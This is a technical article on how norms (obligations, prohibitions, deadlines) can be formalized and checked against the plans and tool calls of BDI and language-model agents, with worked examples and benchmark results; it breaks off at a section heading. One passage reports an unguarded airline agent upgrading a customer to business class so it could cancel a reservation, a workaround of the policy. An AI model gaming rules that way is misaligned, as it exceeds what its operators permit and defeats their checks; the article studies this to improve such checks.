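# Imposing constraints on an AI agent's plans before it acts

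## Goals, plans, intentions and norms

In computer science, an agent is a program that chooses its own actions to bring about some state of the world, called its goal. A plan is a sequence or branching set of actions meant to reach that goal. A norm is a rule that obliges or prohibits something, usually under stated conditions. For example, passengers must hold a valid ticket while they are on the train, and a customer-service program must not issue a refund above a certain sum. Anyone with a record of the agent's actions can check afterwards whether it broke a norm. Checking the plan beforehand is more useful, since a refund or a deleted file may be hard to undo, but it is also more difficult because it requires a plan that a program can read.

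Researchers have argued for about thirty years that norms are a good way to regulate software agents. Much of their work concerns BDI agents, which store their beliefs, desires and intentions as separate data. Most of the agents that now write software or handle customer accounts are instead language-model agents. In these, a language model (a system trained to continue text) chooses a tool call, which is one action on the outside world, such as a file write or a database update. The model then receives the result and chooses again until the task is done.

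### One pass through a BDI agent

The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that intentions have their own role in practical reasoning and do not reduce to beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned the idea into a program with a queue of incoming events and a loop that updates three data structures: beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs hold the program's information about its surroundings, and they may be wrong because sensors are imprecise and conditions change. Desires, which most later writers call goals, are the program's objectives, and some may conflict with others. Intentions record the course of action the program has currently settled on.

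Rao and Georgeff had agents store intentions to save time. Their main application was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. The wind can change while such a system is still working out a landing sequence. If the system recalculated everything at every change, it would have little time left to act, but if it never reconsidered, it might continue with a sequence that no longer worked. Storing an intention lets it reconsider only under certain conditions. The sequencing agent in OASIS keeps to its schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed, or until it no longer believes that the next one can meet its assigned arrival time. A wind shift that leaves every arrival time achievable therefore doesn't trigger a recalculation. Rao and Georgeff also expected separate data structures to make such systems easier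 to verify, and work on norms depends heavily on this advantage.

A BDI agent of this type usually picks its plans from a library that its programmers wrote in advance, rather than inventing them. In *BDI Agent Architectures*, de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan divide each plan into a trigger (the event or goal it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable) and a body of steps. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, use the example of an agent with four plans for getting to work. Suppose the office is far away and the agent has no car. One pass of the cycle then runs as follows.

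1. The agent perceives what is new. The goal of getting to work has arrived in its event queue, along with a report of its location.
2. It updates its beliefs: the office is far away.
3. It finds the relevant plans, those whose trigger matches the goal. They are walking, sharing a ride, driving and taking public transport.
4. It keeps the applicable ones. Walking requires a short distance and driving requires a car, so ride-sharing and public transport remain.
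5. It adopts one of them, say public transport, as an intention. The body of that plan is now in the agent's memory: go to the station, board the train, wait until it arrives, get off.
6. It executes one step and starts the cycle again.

A step may itself be a goal. For example, the agent could get to the station by walking or taking a bus. On the next pass, the agent looks for plans for this smaller goal and places the one it chooses on top of the plan that called for it. An intention is therefore a stack of plans, to which the agent adds more detailed plans as it goes. But after step 5, before the agent has left home, another program can read the four steps and find that none of them is to buy a ticket.

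### The loop of a language-model agent

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a well-documented example of the newer design. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the program around the model first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic describes the same cycle in the documentation for its own coding agent, Claude Code.

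Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, so the agent's working state is a text that keeps growing. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. The model's reasoning between tool calls also comes back as a summary and encrypted content. Codex's loop lacks most of the parts that the BDI agent stores.

| Part | BDI agent | Language-model agent |
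|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | A set of facts that a program can query | Statements spread through the prompt, and whatever the model infers from them |
| Goals | A list of goals, each a separate entry | The user's request, as text |
| Plan library | Plans with triggers and context conditions | None; the model composes steps as it goes |
| Intention | A stack of adopted plans | None; sometimes a plan written as text |
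| Next action | The next step of a stored plan | The tool call the model has just requested |

The row for intentions needs a qualification, because Codex does give the model a tool called "update_plan" for writing and revising a plan for the task. A BDI interpreter takes its next action from the intention stack, so a checker can read the same plan that the interpreter executes. In the loop that Bolin describes, the next action instead comes from a new query to the model, with the written plan included in the prompt. The model will often follow that plan, but no step of the loop compares the next tool call with it.

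*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes agents that combine a language model with a belief-desire-intention (BDI) structure. The BDI structure provides the overall framework, while the language model updates the beliefs, which are written in ordinary language, and selects the intentions. According to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), systems built on language models hold intentions either as plain text or inside the model's internal representation. A person can read an intention in plain text, but a program has to translate it before testing it against a formula. If the intention is inside the model's internal representation, a person can't read it and a program can't test it.

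### Obligations, prohibitions, permissions and sanctions

An obligation is a norm that requires the agent to do something or bring something about, often by a deadline. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes a researcher who reviews papers for a conference. The reviewer has an obligation only once the conference is collecting reviews and has assigned them a paper. They must then return the review before the authors receive their notifications. The sanction, or penalty for violating the norm, is being blacklisted.

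A prohibition says that the agent must not take a certain action or bring about a certain outcome while the norm is in force. The same conference might forbid papers longer than eight pages and reject without review any that exceed the limit. In Alechina and colleagues' scheme, an agent that fails to meet an obligation incurs the sanction once, when the deadline passes, whereas an agent that breaks a prohibition incurs it at each violation.

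A permission allows the agent to do something. Winikoff and colleagues leave permissions out of their method because permissions do not constrain behavior. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) treats every action as permitted unless a norm prohibits it. Permissions matter more when they make an exception to a prohibition, or when tools are prohibited by default and the agent may use only those on an approved list.

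Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, used "norm" more narrowly, for standards with no direct penalty. Starting work at nine is a norm in their sense if employees do it because it is the custom and makes meetings easier to plan, but it is an obligation if the employer docks the pay of people who come late. Work on engineered agents now mostly uses "norm" for explicit rules of the second sort, including both obligations and prohibitions.

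### Actions, states and goals

Norms also differ in what they apply to, and this determines how much information a checker needs. A ban on phone calls on the train, for example, applies to an action. A program can enforce it by looking for that action in the plan, provided it can determine when the agent is on a train.

A ban on being on the train without a ticket applies to a state rather than to any single action in the agent's plan. The checker therefore needs an effect model, which states what each action requires beforehand and changes afterwards. Alechina and colleagues assume that one exists. They collect the effects of all the outward actions in a plan, and the plan violates a prohibition if the banned condition is among them. This works when a single action brings about the banned condition. But boarding only puts the agent on the train, and the agent already lacked a ticket. To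 detect this combination, the checker has to track which facts hold after each step.

Winikoff and colleagues point out that BDI platforms do not ordinarily look ahead to check whether an action will lead to a forbidden state. They suggest banning the action instead, so that a rule against travelling without a ticket becomes a rule against boarding without one. They add that this substitute often works, but that the two rules are not equivalent. For example, if a ticket expires halfway through the journey, the agent ends up in the forbidden state without having boarded illegally.

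A norm can also govern which goals the agent may take on. Suppose an employer rules that staff with a fever must not set out for the office. The rule excludes all four ways of traveling at once, and a checker can apply it without reading any of the plans, though it needs access to the agent's goal. Dignum and colleagues describe a related case in which Al has promised to do a task for Bob and must tell Bob if he does not intend to do it. Whether that duty applies depends entirely on Al's intentions, so an agent subject to such a norm needs an explicit record of what it intends.

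### Regimentation, or violation at a price

Regimentation makes violating a norm impossible, while enforcement leaves violation possible but penalizes it. A railway regiments its ticket rule if it installs gates that open only for a valid ticket, and enforces the rule if it leaves the platform open and fines the people its inspectors catch without one. Shams and colleagues describe regimented norms as hard constraints, which guarantee compliance but greatly restrict the agent's autonomy, and enforced norms as soft constraints.

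One example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. One norm forbids it to build a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, with a penalty of 5 for a violation. Another obliges it to stop the water distribution within two time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10. The survivors' camp, which needs the shelter, has a value of 18. If the designers regimented the first norm, the agent could not choose any plan with an early shelter, whereas under the penalty it can still choose such a plan, but the plan's value drops by 5.

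Many researchers who study norms want agents to be able to violate them. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of people who broke COVID lockdown rules because they felt they needed to see their families, and they regard this flexibility as part of what makes norms useful. Dignum and colleagues objected for the same reason to using norms as a simple filter on an agent's goals. The agent would then obey whenever it could, and they wanted it to decide whether to obey.

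A sanction can influence only an agent that takes sanctions into account when choosing what to do. In the programming language of Alechina and colleagues, the programmer supplies a ranking of goals and sanctions for this purpose. The basic loop of a language-model agent stores no such ranking, and a fine announced in the prompt only adds text to the model's input. Someone must also be able to enforce the sanction. Winikoff and colleagues note that a sanction is usually another norm (the violator must pay the fine), which may need its own sanction, and that this series ends only where someone can force the punishment on the violator.

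Regimentation is simplest for prohibitions, because a program can refuse to carry out a forbidden action. Refusal alone cannot make an agent do something it has left out, so to regiment an obligation, a designer has to add the missing step to the plan or block later steps until the agent has performed it, as a ticket gate does.

### The three moments before an action

Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000) proposed in *Deliberative Normative Agents* that norms should influence an agent's deliberation when it generates and selects goals and plans. These activities lead to two decisions, adopting a goal and adopting a plan. A checker can examine each decision before the agent makes it, and can also examine each action just before the agent executes it. At all three points, the step being checked has not yet changed the world, but the checker has different information at each.

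When the agent adopts a goal, the checker can read the goal and the agent's current beliefs. That is enough to apply the rule about staff with a fever, but not the ticket rule, because getting to work doesn't in itself break that rule and three of the four plans for it involve no train. Checking also depends on how the goal is expressed. De Silva and colleagues distinguish languages in which a goal describes a state to reach from those in which it names a task to perform. A checker can compare a described state directly with a forbidden one, but to check a named task it has to know what performing the task would involve.

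When the agent adopts a plan, the checker can read the steps in order. It can detect a missing step, such as buying a ticket, and with an effect model it can work out the combined effect of several steps. But if a step is a goal for which the agent has not yet chosen a plan, the checker must either go through every plan in the library that could achieve it or wait and test each one as the agent adopts it. The checker's predictions can also be wrong, for example if the plan includes buying a ticket at the station and the machine there is out of order.

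Just before an action, the checker can read the action's actual details, such as the sum to refund or the file to delete. It can also read the agent's latest beliefs and the trace, which is the ordered record of what the agent has done so far. If the agent is about to board and has bought no ticket, the checker can detect the violation. It cannot see later steps unless a stored plan lists them. If the agent walks to the station without a ticket, the checker cannot tell from that action whether the agent will buy one there, and an obligation is not violated before its deadline.

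In a language-model agent, the ordinary loop allows a check at this last moment, because the surrounding program carries out the tool calls and can block them. Which calls are covered depends on how the developers built the program. Bolin notes that Codex's restrictions on file and network access apply only to its own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. To add a check at plan adoption, developers must have the model write a plan and the program stop to examine it before allowing any tool call that changes something. At the adoption of a goal, a checker can read what the user asked for, but if the model takes up a further aim along the way, the loop does not record it separately.

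## Writing a rule so that a program can check it

People told that passengers need a valid ticket can usually work out who counts as a passenger and when the rule starts to apply. A program can check only what someone has written down, so the rule's author has to state both points.

### The parts of a norm

Winikoff and colleagues write norms in a format called ADICO, which Crawford and Ostrom introduced. The letters stand for attributes (whom the norm covers), deontic (must, must not or may), aim (the action or condition in question), condition (when the norm applies) and "or else" (what follows a violation). A norm applies only if the attributes and the condition both hold. For example, the ticket norm does not cover conductors, who ride the train but are not passengers.

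The parts of an ADICO norm are still phrases in ordinary language. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues instead use logical formulas that a BDI agent can compare with its beliefs. Their system, ν-BDI, stores a norm as a deontic formula, an activation condition, an expiration condition and an identifier.

| ADICO part | Ticket norm | Counterpart in ν-BDI |
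|---|---|---|
| Attributes | A passenger of public transport | A name or variable for the agent |
| Deontic | Must | O (obligation) or F (prohibition) |
| Aim | Have a valid ticket | An action or a belief |
| Condition | When riding public transport | Activation and expiration conditions |
| Or else | Pay a fine | None |

Their example is a software assistant that helps emergency crews during a flood. One of its norms looks like this, with the agent's name left out:

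⟨ F evacuate(X, Y), ¬safe(Y), safe(Y), f1 ⟩

X is the area people leave, Y is the area they go to, and ¬ means "not". Under this rule, the agent must not evacuate anyone to an area from the moment it believes the area is unsafe until it believes the area is safe again.

The four items form a template. When the agent comes to believe that area 2 is unsafe, the program makes a copy of the norm for area 2, and it deletes that copy once area 2 is safe. The agent's own plan can cause a copy to be made. In the flood example, the plan is to isolate area 1, evacuate its residents and then send in emergency services, but isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. Evacuating residents to area 2 was allowed when the plan began, but it violates a norm by the time the agent reaches that step. A checker that used only the norms in force at the start would miss the violation.

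### Why an obligation needs a deadline

If a trace doesn't contain a required action, the agent may still perform it later. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that a program can therefore recognize a violated obligation only when the norm expires, although it can recognize a fulfilled one immediately. For a prohibition, the program can recognize a violation immediately but can confirm compliance only when the norm expires.

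*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) defines an obligation as violated at time t if its condition holds, the records contain no sign of the required action, and t is later than the deadline. Without a deadline, the last test can never succeed, so the records can never show a violation. A program can therefore check the obligation "refund the customer" only if it includes a deadline, such as "within five days of receiving the returned item."

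One remedy is to set a default deadline. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) treats the last state of every trace as the deadline, so no obligation is left undecided. This suits an agent that handles one task at a time and has no obligations after the task ends, but it suits a BDI agent less well, because the agent's next plan may fulfill an obligation that an earlier plan left open.

Whoever writes a norm also has to decide what happens after the deadline. In ν-BDI, an expired obligation disappears, possibly with a penalty. But someone who misses a tax deadline still owes the tax. Expressing this requires either a deadline separate from the expiration condition or another norm about late payment.

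Some obligations last for a whole period. The ticket norm, for example, requires passengers to have a ticket throughout the ride. Meneguzzi and colleagues leave such obligations for future work and cover only obligations that an agent fulfills once, such as buying a ticket.

### Actions, states and ranges of values

Whether a behavior violates a norm can depend on whether the norm applies to the action or to the state the action produces. Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate this with opiates. As they describe it, the law forbids taking heroin but doesn't forbid being under the influence of an opiate, since a patient may be taking prescribed morphine. A ban on the state would wrongly include that patient. A ban on taking heroin would avoid this problem, but the rule's author would also have to list every other illegal opiate.

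In ν-BDI, a norm about a state is, strictly speaking, a norm about the agent's beliefs. The agent must not come to believe that the forbidden condition is true. The program can check this by looking at the agent's stored facts. To predict how a plan will change those facts, it assumes that every action succeeds and has exactly its stated effects.

ν-BDI lets a norm include variables with numerical constraints, so one norm can cover a range of cases. For example, a single norm can prohibit a robot from moving to any position where X is between 100 and 500 and Y is between 5 and 45. Without variables, each position would need its own prohibition, for a total of 16,441 if the coordinates are whole numbers. A company could limit refunds in the same way, by prohibiting the refund action for any amount above $500.

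The variables work differently in obligations and prohibitions. A second norm in the flood example obliges the agent to send emergency services to an evacuated high-risk area from a nearby area numbered one to three higher. For area 1, the agent can fulfill the norm by sending crews from any one of areas 2, 3 and 4. A prohibition with the same range would forbid sending crews from any of them.

### A rule as a formula over a trace

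A language-model agent has no stored beliefs to test, but the program around the model can keep a trace of its tool calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write norms as formulas over such traces, and use them both to verify plans and to block individual calls. One of their examples comes from an airline's customer-service policy, under which an agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer has not yet flown any of its flights. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

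∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true

In words, the rule is that before every call c that cancels a reservation, there is a call c′ to the flown-flight check that concerned the same reservation and returned "true", meaning that no flight has been flown.

The clauses after the second full stop in the formula are all necessary. Without the clause about order, the agent could cancel first and check afterwards. If the reservation numbers didn't have to match, a check on another customer's booking would satisfy the formula. Without the clause about the result, the agent could run the check, learn that the customer had already flown, and cancel anyway. A trace with no cancellation satisfies the formula because there is no call c to test.

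The rule depends on whether a flight has been flown, but the formula tests only whether the trace shows that the agent asked and received the right answer. If a flight departs between the check and the cancellation, the trace still satisfies the formula.

The wording also depends on the available tools. In the version that He and colleagues used in their experiments, the check takes a list of flights instead of a reservation number, so the formula also requires an earlier lookup of the reservation, and the check must use the flights returned by that lookup. Another of their rules requires the amount of a refund to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This excludes an amount that the model made up, but not one that it calculated wrongly from the right data.

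Many researchers write rules about order in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The flown-flight rule becomes "no cancellation until the check has returned true". The basic form of temporal logic has no variables, so it needs a separate formula for each reservation. It also describes runs that go on forever, whereas plans and traces end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, therefore defines a safe plan using LTLf, a version for finite traces.

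The difference matters for obligations. A rule that an event must "eventually" occur has no deadline on an endless run, but on a finite trace the event must occur by the last step. For example, a rule in He et al. requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. If the trace ends without that read, the agent has violated the rule.

### Conflicts and exceptions

An agent may be unable to follow two norms together even if each is clear. In ν-BDI, an obligation and a prohibition can conflict if they concern the same action or belief, are active at overlapping times and cover overlapping values. Some overlaps are harmless. If the agent must send crews from area 2, 3 or 4 and must not take any from area 3, it can use area 2. If the ban covers all three areas, whatever the agent does will violate a norm.

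People also change their rules over time, usually without withdrawing the old ones. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) studies an assistant that holds private information about a user called Karli. The method first needs a default for cases that Karli has never mentioned. The suggested default is that sensitive acts, such as sharing personal data, are forbidden unless Karli has permitted them, while simple acts, such as walking, are allowed unless Karli has forbidden them.

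Under the stricter default, the assistant may share something only if Karli has given a permission that covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that applies to the case defeats the permission unless it is at least as broad as the permission and Karli stated it earlier. The method gives these results:

| Karli's statements | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| First, don't share my medical records; later, you may tell my husband my prescriptions | Tell the husband about prescriptions, and share nothing else |
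| First, you must share my health conditions with my children; later, don't share my medical records | Share nothing, even with the children |
| In either order: you may share my medical records; don't tell my husband my prescriptions | Share the records, except prescriptions with the husband |
| In either order: you may share my medical records; don't upset my husband | Share the records unless doing so would upset the husband |

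The second result is debatable, because Karli may have meant to keep the arrangement with the children and not thought to mention it. Staying silent is probably the less harmful mistake with medical records, but it might not be with another kind of rule. The last result depends on background knowledge, because the program has to work out whether sharing a particular record would upset the husband.

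Olson and colleagues built the method into a dialogue program, SocialBot, and tested it on 1,536 synthetic conversations. In one of them, Plato likes juice and soda. He forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits it to share his preferences about juice. The permission covers fewer drinks but more people, so neither statement falls entirely within the other. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot correctly declines to answer.

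SocialBot gave the expected answer in every conversation. The researchers generated the conversations from the same types of conflict that the method defines, so the score mainly confirms that the program carries out the method and is weaker evidence that the method matches what people mean. The test also involved only one action, sharing a preference, and the method handles one person's norms at a time. The method treats obligations only as permissions. Karli's instruction to share health conditions with the children allows the assistant to share them but never causes it to, and the program wouldn't detect a failure to share them.

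### Duties that arise from a violation

The "or else" part of an ADICO norm creates a duty that applies only after someone has broken the norm. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it causes trouble in standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation and permission. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, discuss an example with these four statements:

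1. There ought to be no dogs.
2. It ought to be that if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs.
3. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs.
4. There are dogs.

The first two statements imply that there ought to be no warning signs, and the last two imply that there ought to be some. This leads to a contradiction in the logic, even though the statements make sense to a person.

Gupta and colleagues use answer set programming, in which a program computes every set of facts that is consistent with its rules. They write each obligation as a constraint that rules out unacceptable sets, and certain facts can switch a constraint off. In one example, one constraint forbids dogs and another requires a warning sign if there are dogs. When the program is given the fact that there are dogs, it drops the first constraint, and the only set left contains both dogs and a warning sign.

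Exceptions work the same way. A rule against eating with one's fingers lapses when the host serves asparagus. In a longer example, someone who borrows a car must return it, and anyone who returns it must do so by noon with the battery as full as before. If the car is wrecked, the program drops the duty to return it. If the borrower is ill, only the noon deadline lapses.

This removes the contradiction, but it also means that breaking a rule can switch the rule off, which is a drawback for anyone who supervises an agent. Gupta and colleagues regard it as an advantage that they need no separate notion of a violation, but a supervisor needs one, at least to know that a fine is due. In ν-BDI, if an obligation expires unfulfilled, the program records as a fact that the agent violated it. A second norm could use this fact as its activation condition, so that the duty to pay a fine would begin when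 the program recorded a ride without a ticket. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest using the record for contrary-to-duty norms but leave the details to future work.

### Translating a policy from ordinary language

Most organizations write their policies in prose, and translating them into formulas by hand takes time and training. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes an alternative called autoformalization, in which a program translates ordinary language into formal statements that a machine can verify. Language models have made this practical, but a translation can be valid code and still differ in meaning from the original policy.

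Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured that difference for planning problems. They gave models a description of a task, such as rearranging blocks into towers, and asked for a translation into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The models received the PDDL domain file, which contains an effect model, and had to write the problem file, which states the starting situation and the goal. To check whether each answer had the right meaning, the researchers converted it and a reference solution into graphs, filled in the facts that each goal implied, and tested whether the graphs matched.

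GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its answers had the right meaning. The best model fine-tuned for the task reached 34.2%. Some failures were formal errors rather than misreadings. The models often added object types that the supplied domain did not use, probably because they had seen other versions of the same puzzles in training.

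Dantas and colleagues cite these two percentages when they call specification the bottleneck in making language-model agents safe. The figures come from testing 2024 models on planning problems in three toy domains, not on norms. More recent results vary widely between benchmarks. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) let a small older model, GPT-4.1 mini, revise its answer up to twice after automatic feedback. It got the meaning right in 26.7% of 60 Planetarium problems, or 41.7% when the prompt included one worked example. On another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, it reached 84.2% without an example and 71.4% with one. Part of the gap may arise because AutoPlanBench's descriptions list the facts in the reference solution one by one, whereas many Planetarium descriptions only summarize the situation.

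Rosa and colleagues also tested whether automatic checks can distinguish good translations from bad ones. Their pipeline accepted an answer if it was valid, a planner could solve it and a language model judged it faithful to the description. On problems involving time or quantities, the pipeline accepted 73.3% of the answers when the prompt included an example, but only 6.7% matched the reference. Some of the others may have been correct, since there can be several ways to write the same problem. But when the researchers checked 24 answers by hand, the language model's verdict matched theirs on only 13. They report the same general pattern with the newer models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, where the pipeline often accepted the answers but matches with the reference varied more.

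Other kinds of translation have gone better. According to *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), a small model trained for the purpose translated sentences into temporal logic with over 95% accuracy in 2023. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes Monty, a system that generates several candidate formulas for a statement about a program and selects one. It succeeded in 89.7% of cases on its main dataset with one openly available model and in 75.7% with another. Monty did worse when the statement was misleading or wrong, because the models tended to produce formulas that looked valid. The same tendency could turn an unusual but intended rule in an agent's policy into a more ordinary one.

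Generating several candidate formulas also helps reveal ambiguity in a rule. *Safe Autoformalization* orders the candidates by entailment, where one formula entails another if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, a flown-flight rule that requires a check on the same reservation entails a looser rule that accepts a check on any reservation. Where two candidates differ, the policy writer can see which question the original sentence left open.

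Some goals have no correct translation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) uses a benchmark of 90 goals written by a company's employees, more than half of them by people who had never used PDDL. PDDL cannot express 45 of the goals, so a good translator has to recognize those and decline to translate them.

He and colleagues have a language model draft the formulas from the policy and the descriptions of the tools, then inspect the drafts by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that at least one formula covers each rule about changing data that a trace of tool calls can test. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a retailer and 41 for work with files and other software tools. When the researchers later audited their results, they still had to correct formulas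 that misstated the policy and add formulas for rules that had none.

One of the published airline formulas still looks too loose. It permits a cancellation if the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is in business class or the reservation is insured. An example plan in the same paper accepts insurance only if the reason for canceling is health or weather, but the formula does not include that restriction. The business class condition may also be a loophole. In one test without safeguards, an agent upgraded a customer to business class and then canceled the reservation, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy does not permit. If the agent had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, the record would have shown business class, and the trace would have satisfied the formula.

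## Removing forbidden plans and generating permitted ones

If a checker finds a forbidden step in a BDI agent's plan, the agent still needs a way to reach its goal. Designers can edit the plan library so that the agent finds only plans that comply with its norms. Or they can give the agent a planner, a program that works out a new sequence of actions for each goal, and build the norms into its search.

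### Editing the plan library

In 2009, Meneguzzi and Luck published a method for editing an agent's plan library. As Winikoff and colleagues summarize it, the agent handles obligations by adding goals and prohibitions by suppressing plans. The method consists of extra plans for an agent written in AgentSpeak(L), a BDI programming language, which is extended to let the agent reason about its own plans.

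Once the agent has accepted an obligation, it waits until the norm's activation condition is met. If the norm requires a state, the agent adds that state to its goals and looks for a plan to achieve it, as it would for any other goal. If the norm requires an action, the agent adds a plan that contains the action, with the activation condition as the plan's trigger.

A prohibition takes more steps:

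1. The norm's activation condition becomes true.
2. The agent goes through its current intentions and drops any that would violate the norm.
3. It goes through the plan library and suppresses every plan that would violate the norm.
4. When the norm expires, it restores the suppressed plans.

Both scans are necessary. If the agent only dropped intentions, it could choose the same plan again on its next cycle. If it only suppressed plans in the library, a plan it had already adopted would keep running.

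One example is a cleaning robot that must clean the floor at 8:00 and stay out of a classified room. Suppose that the floor is the lobby's, that the ban lasts from 7:30 to 9:00, and that the robot has these plans:

| Plan | Steps | From 7:30 to 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the lobby | Enter the lobby, sweep | Available |
| Clean the classified room | Enter the classified room, sweep | Suppressed |
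| Recharge by the short route | Enter the classified room, leave by the far door, dock | Suppressed |
| Recharge by the long route | Follow the corridor, dock | Available |
| Empty the bins | Enter all ten rooms in turn, emptying each bin | Suppressed |

If the robot is emptying the bins at 7:30, it drops that intention. At 8:00 it gains the goal of a clean lobby and finds a plan for it. If its battery runs low, it takes the corridor. At 9:00 it gets all five plans back, but it won't return to the bins unless something triggers that goal again.

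This robot cannot decide to break a rule, but several earlier architectures gave the agent more choice, including the deliberative normative agent of Castelfranchi and colleagues. Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA architecture labels plans as consistent or inconsistent with the agent's norms but leaves the inconsistent ones available. In *Normative KGP Agents*, Sadri, Stathis and Toni extend an agent model made up of knowledge, goals and plans. Their agent acquires obligations and prohibitions from the roles it plays, and its programmer sets priorities between its personal goals and those created by norms.

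Dropping a forbidden intention can make other, permitted steps unnecessary, as an example from Sadri and colleagues shows. John intends to plant a large tree, finds that his car has broken down and decides to rent a van to bring the tree home. He then realizes that the tree would violate a norm against blocking a neighbor's view. If he gives up the tree, he no longer needs the van, but renting a van breaks no rule, so checking only for forbidden steps could remove the planting and leave the rental in place. The KGP model stores reactions such as the van rental separately and can recompute them from the agent's current plans, so it can remove the rental once the planting is dropped.

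### Harmless uses of a suppressed plan

If the robot suppresses its plan for the bins, nobody empties the bins in the nine rooms it may still enter. The loss can be greater if a plan contains variables. A programmer would normally write a single plan for cleaning any room X, with the steps "enter X" and "sweep". The robot must then decide whether "enter X" matches the ban on entering the classified room. If it does, the robot loses its only cleaning plan and can't clean the lobby at 8:00, even though no norm keeps it out of there. If it doesn't, the robot can still use the plan to enter the classified room. Meneguzzi and colleagues say more generally that earlier norm-aware designs limit an agent's autonomy more than the norms require.

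In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues keep the plan and restrict the values its variables can take. The robot would keep its general cleaning plan, with the added condition that X is not the classified room. In their own example, an agent has a plan for setting up a refugee camp at position (X, Y). The agent gathers intelligence about the site, clears it either by itself or through another organization, and then builds the camp and its roads.

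X and Y each keep the same value in every step, so an early choice limits what the agent can do later. For instance, gathering intelligence at (20, 5) could activate a norm that allows the agent to clear a site itself only where X is at most 8 and Y is 2. The agent then can't clear the site itself without a violation, but the other organization can, so the plan remains usable. A method that suppressed every plan containing a forbidden step would discard the whole plan.

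This precision requires more computation. While X and Y are still undecided, the agent can't determine which norms the intelligence step will trigger, so it has to consider the possible combinations. If a step might trigger any of ten norms, Oren and colleagues' algorithm starts from 1,024 combinations and discards the ones that cannot occur.

### Inserting a missing step

Giving an agent a new goal does not ensure that it performs the resulting action at the right point in its plan. If an agent about to take the train gains the goal of having a ticket, it has separate intentions to travel and to buy a ticket, and neither specifies that it must buy the ticket before boarding. Winikoff and colleagues compared seven earlier approaches, including Meneguzzi and Luck's, and concluded that none could add steps to a plan to comply with a norm.

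Their own method turns the norm into a goal with three plans. One conforms to the norm by buying a ticket, one knowingly violates it, and one covers people the norm doesn't apply to. The programmer then links this goal to the place in the travel plan where the agent can still buy a ticket. In Jason, a widely used language based on AgentSpeak(L), the agent can suspend the travel plan just before going to the station, deal with the norm's goal and then resume the plan. If passengers can buy tickets only at the station, the link has to come later in the plan.

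For a prohibited action, such as making a phone call on the train, the programmer replaces each occurrence with a link to the norm's goal and moves the action into the plan for violating the norm. A designer who wanted to rule out violations could omit that plan.

The programmer has to find the places for these links by hand. A program could find them if it were told the effects of the agent's actions, but Winikoff and colleagues doubt that supplying this information would be worth the extra work. They ran their method on the commuting example, where the agent bought a ticket, rode without one or drove, depending on its preferences. They have not yet measured how much the method slows down a larger system.

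### Forbidden states and the lack of look-ahead

The robot's rule could forbid either entering the classified room or being in it. A ban on being there is harder to apply because BDI platforms do not ordinarily predict where a plan will take the robot. They select a plan by its trigger and context condition, which do not describe the plan's effects.

Looking ahead also takes more work if some steps are goals for which the agent hasn't yet chosen plans. With five such goals and three plans in the library for each, the agent could carry out the plan in 243 ways, and perhaps only a few of them lead through the classified room. A checker that rejected the plan because of those few would also rule out many harmless ways of carrying it out.

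This is why Winikoff and colleagues recommend banning the action that leads to the state. If the robot is already in the classified room at 7:30, a ban on entering allows it to stay, whereas a ban on being there requires it to leave. The ban on the action also has to cover every action that could take the robot into the room. If the library includes "follow the supervisor", the robot could end up there without executing "enter".

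Winikoff and colleagues suggest two ways to overcome this limit. Developers could add look-ahead planning to a BDI platform, or a program could summarize the effects of the actions in each plan and pass the summaries up to the goals and plans that depend on them. Both approaches would require someone to write a model of the actions' effects.

### Weld and Etzioni's constraints against harm

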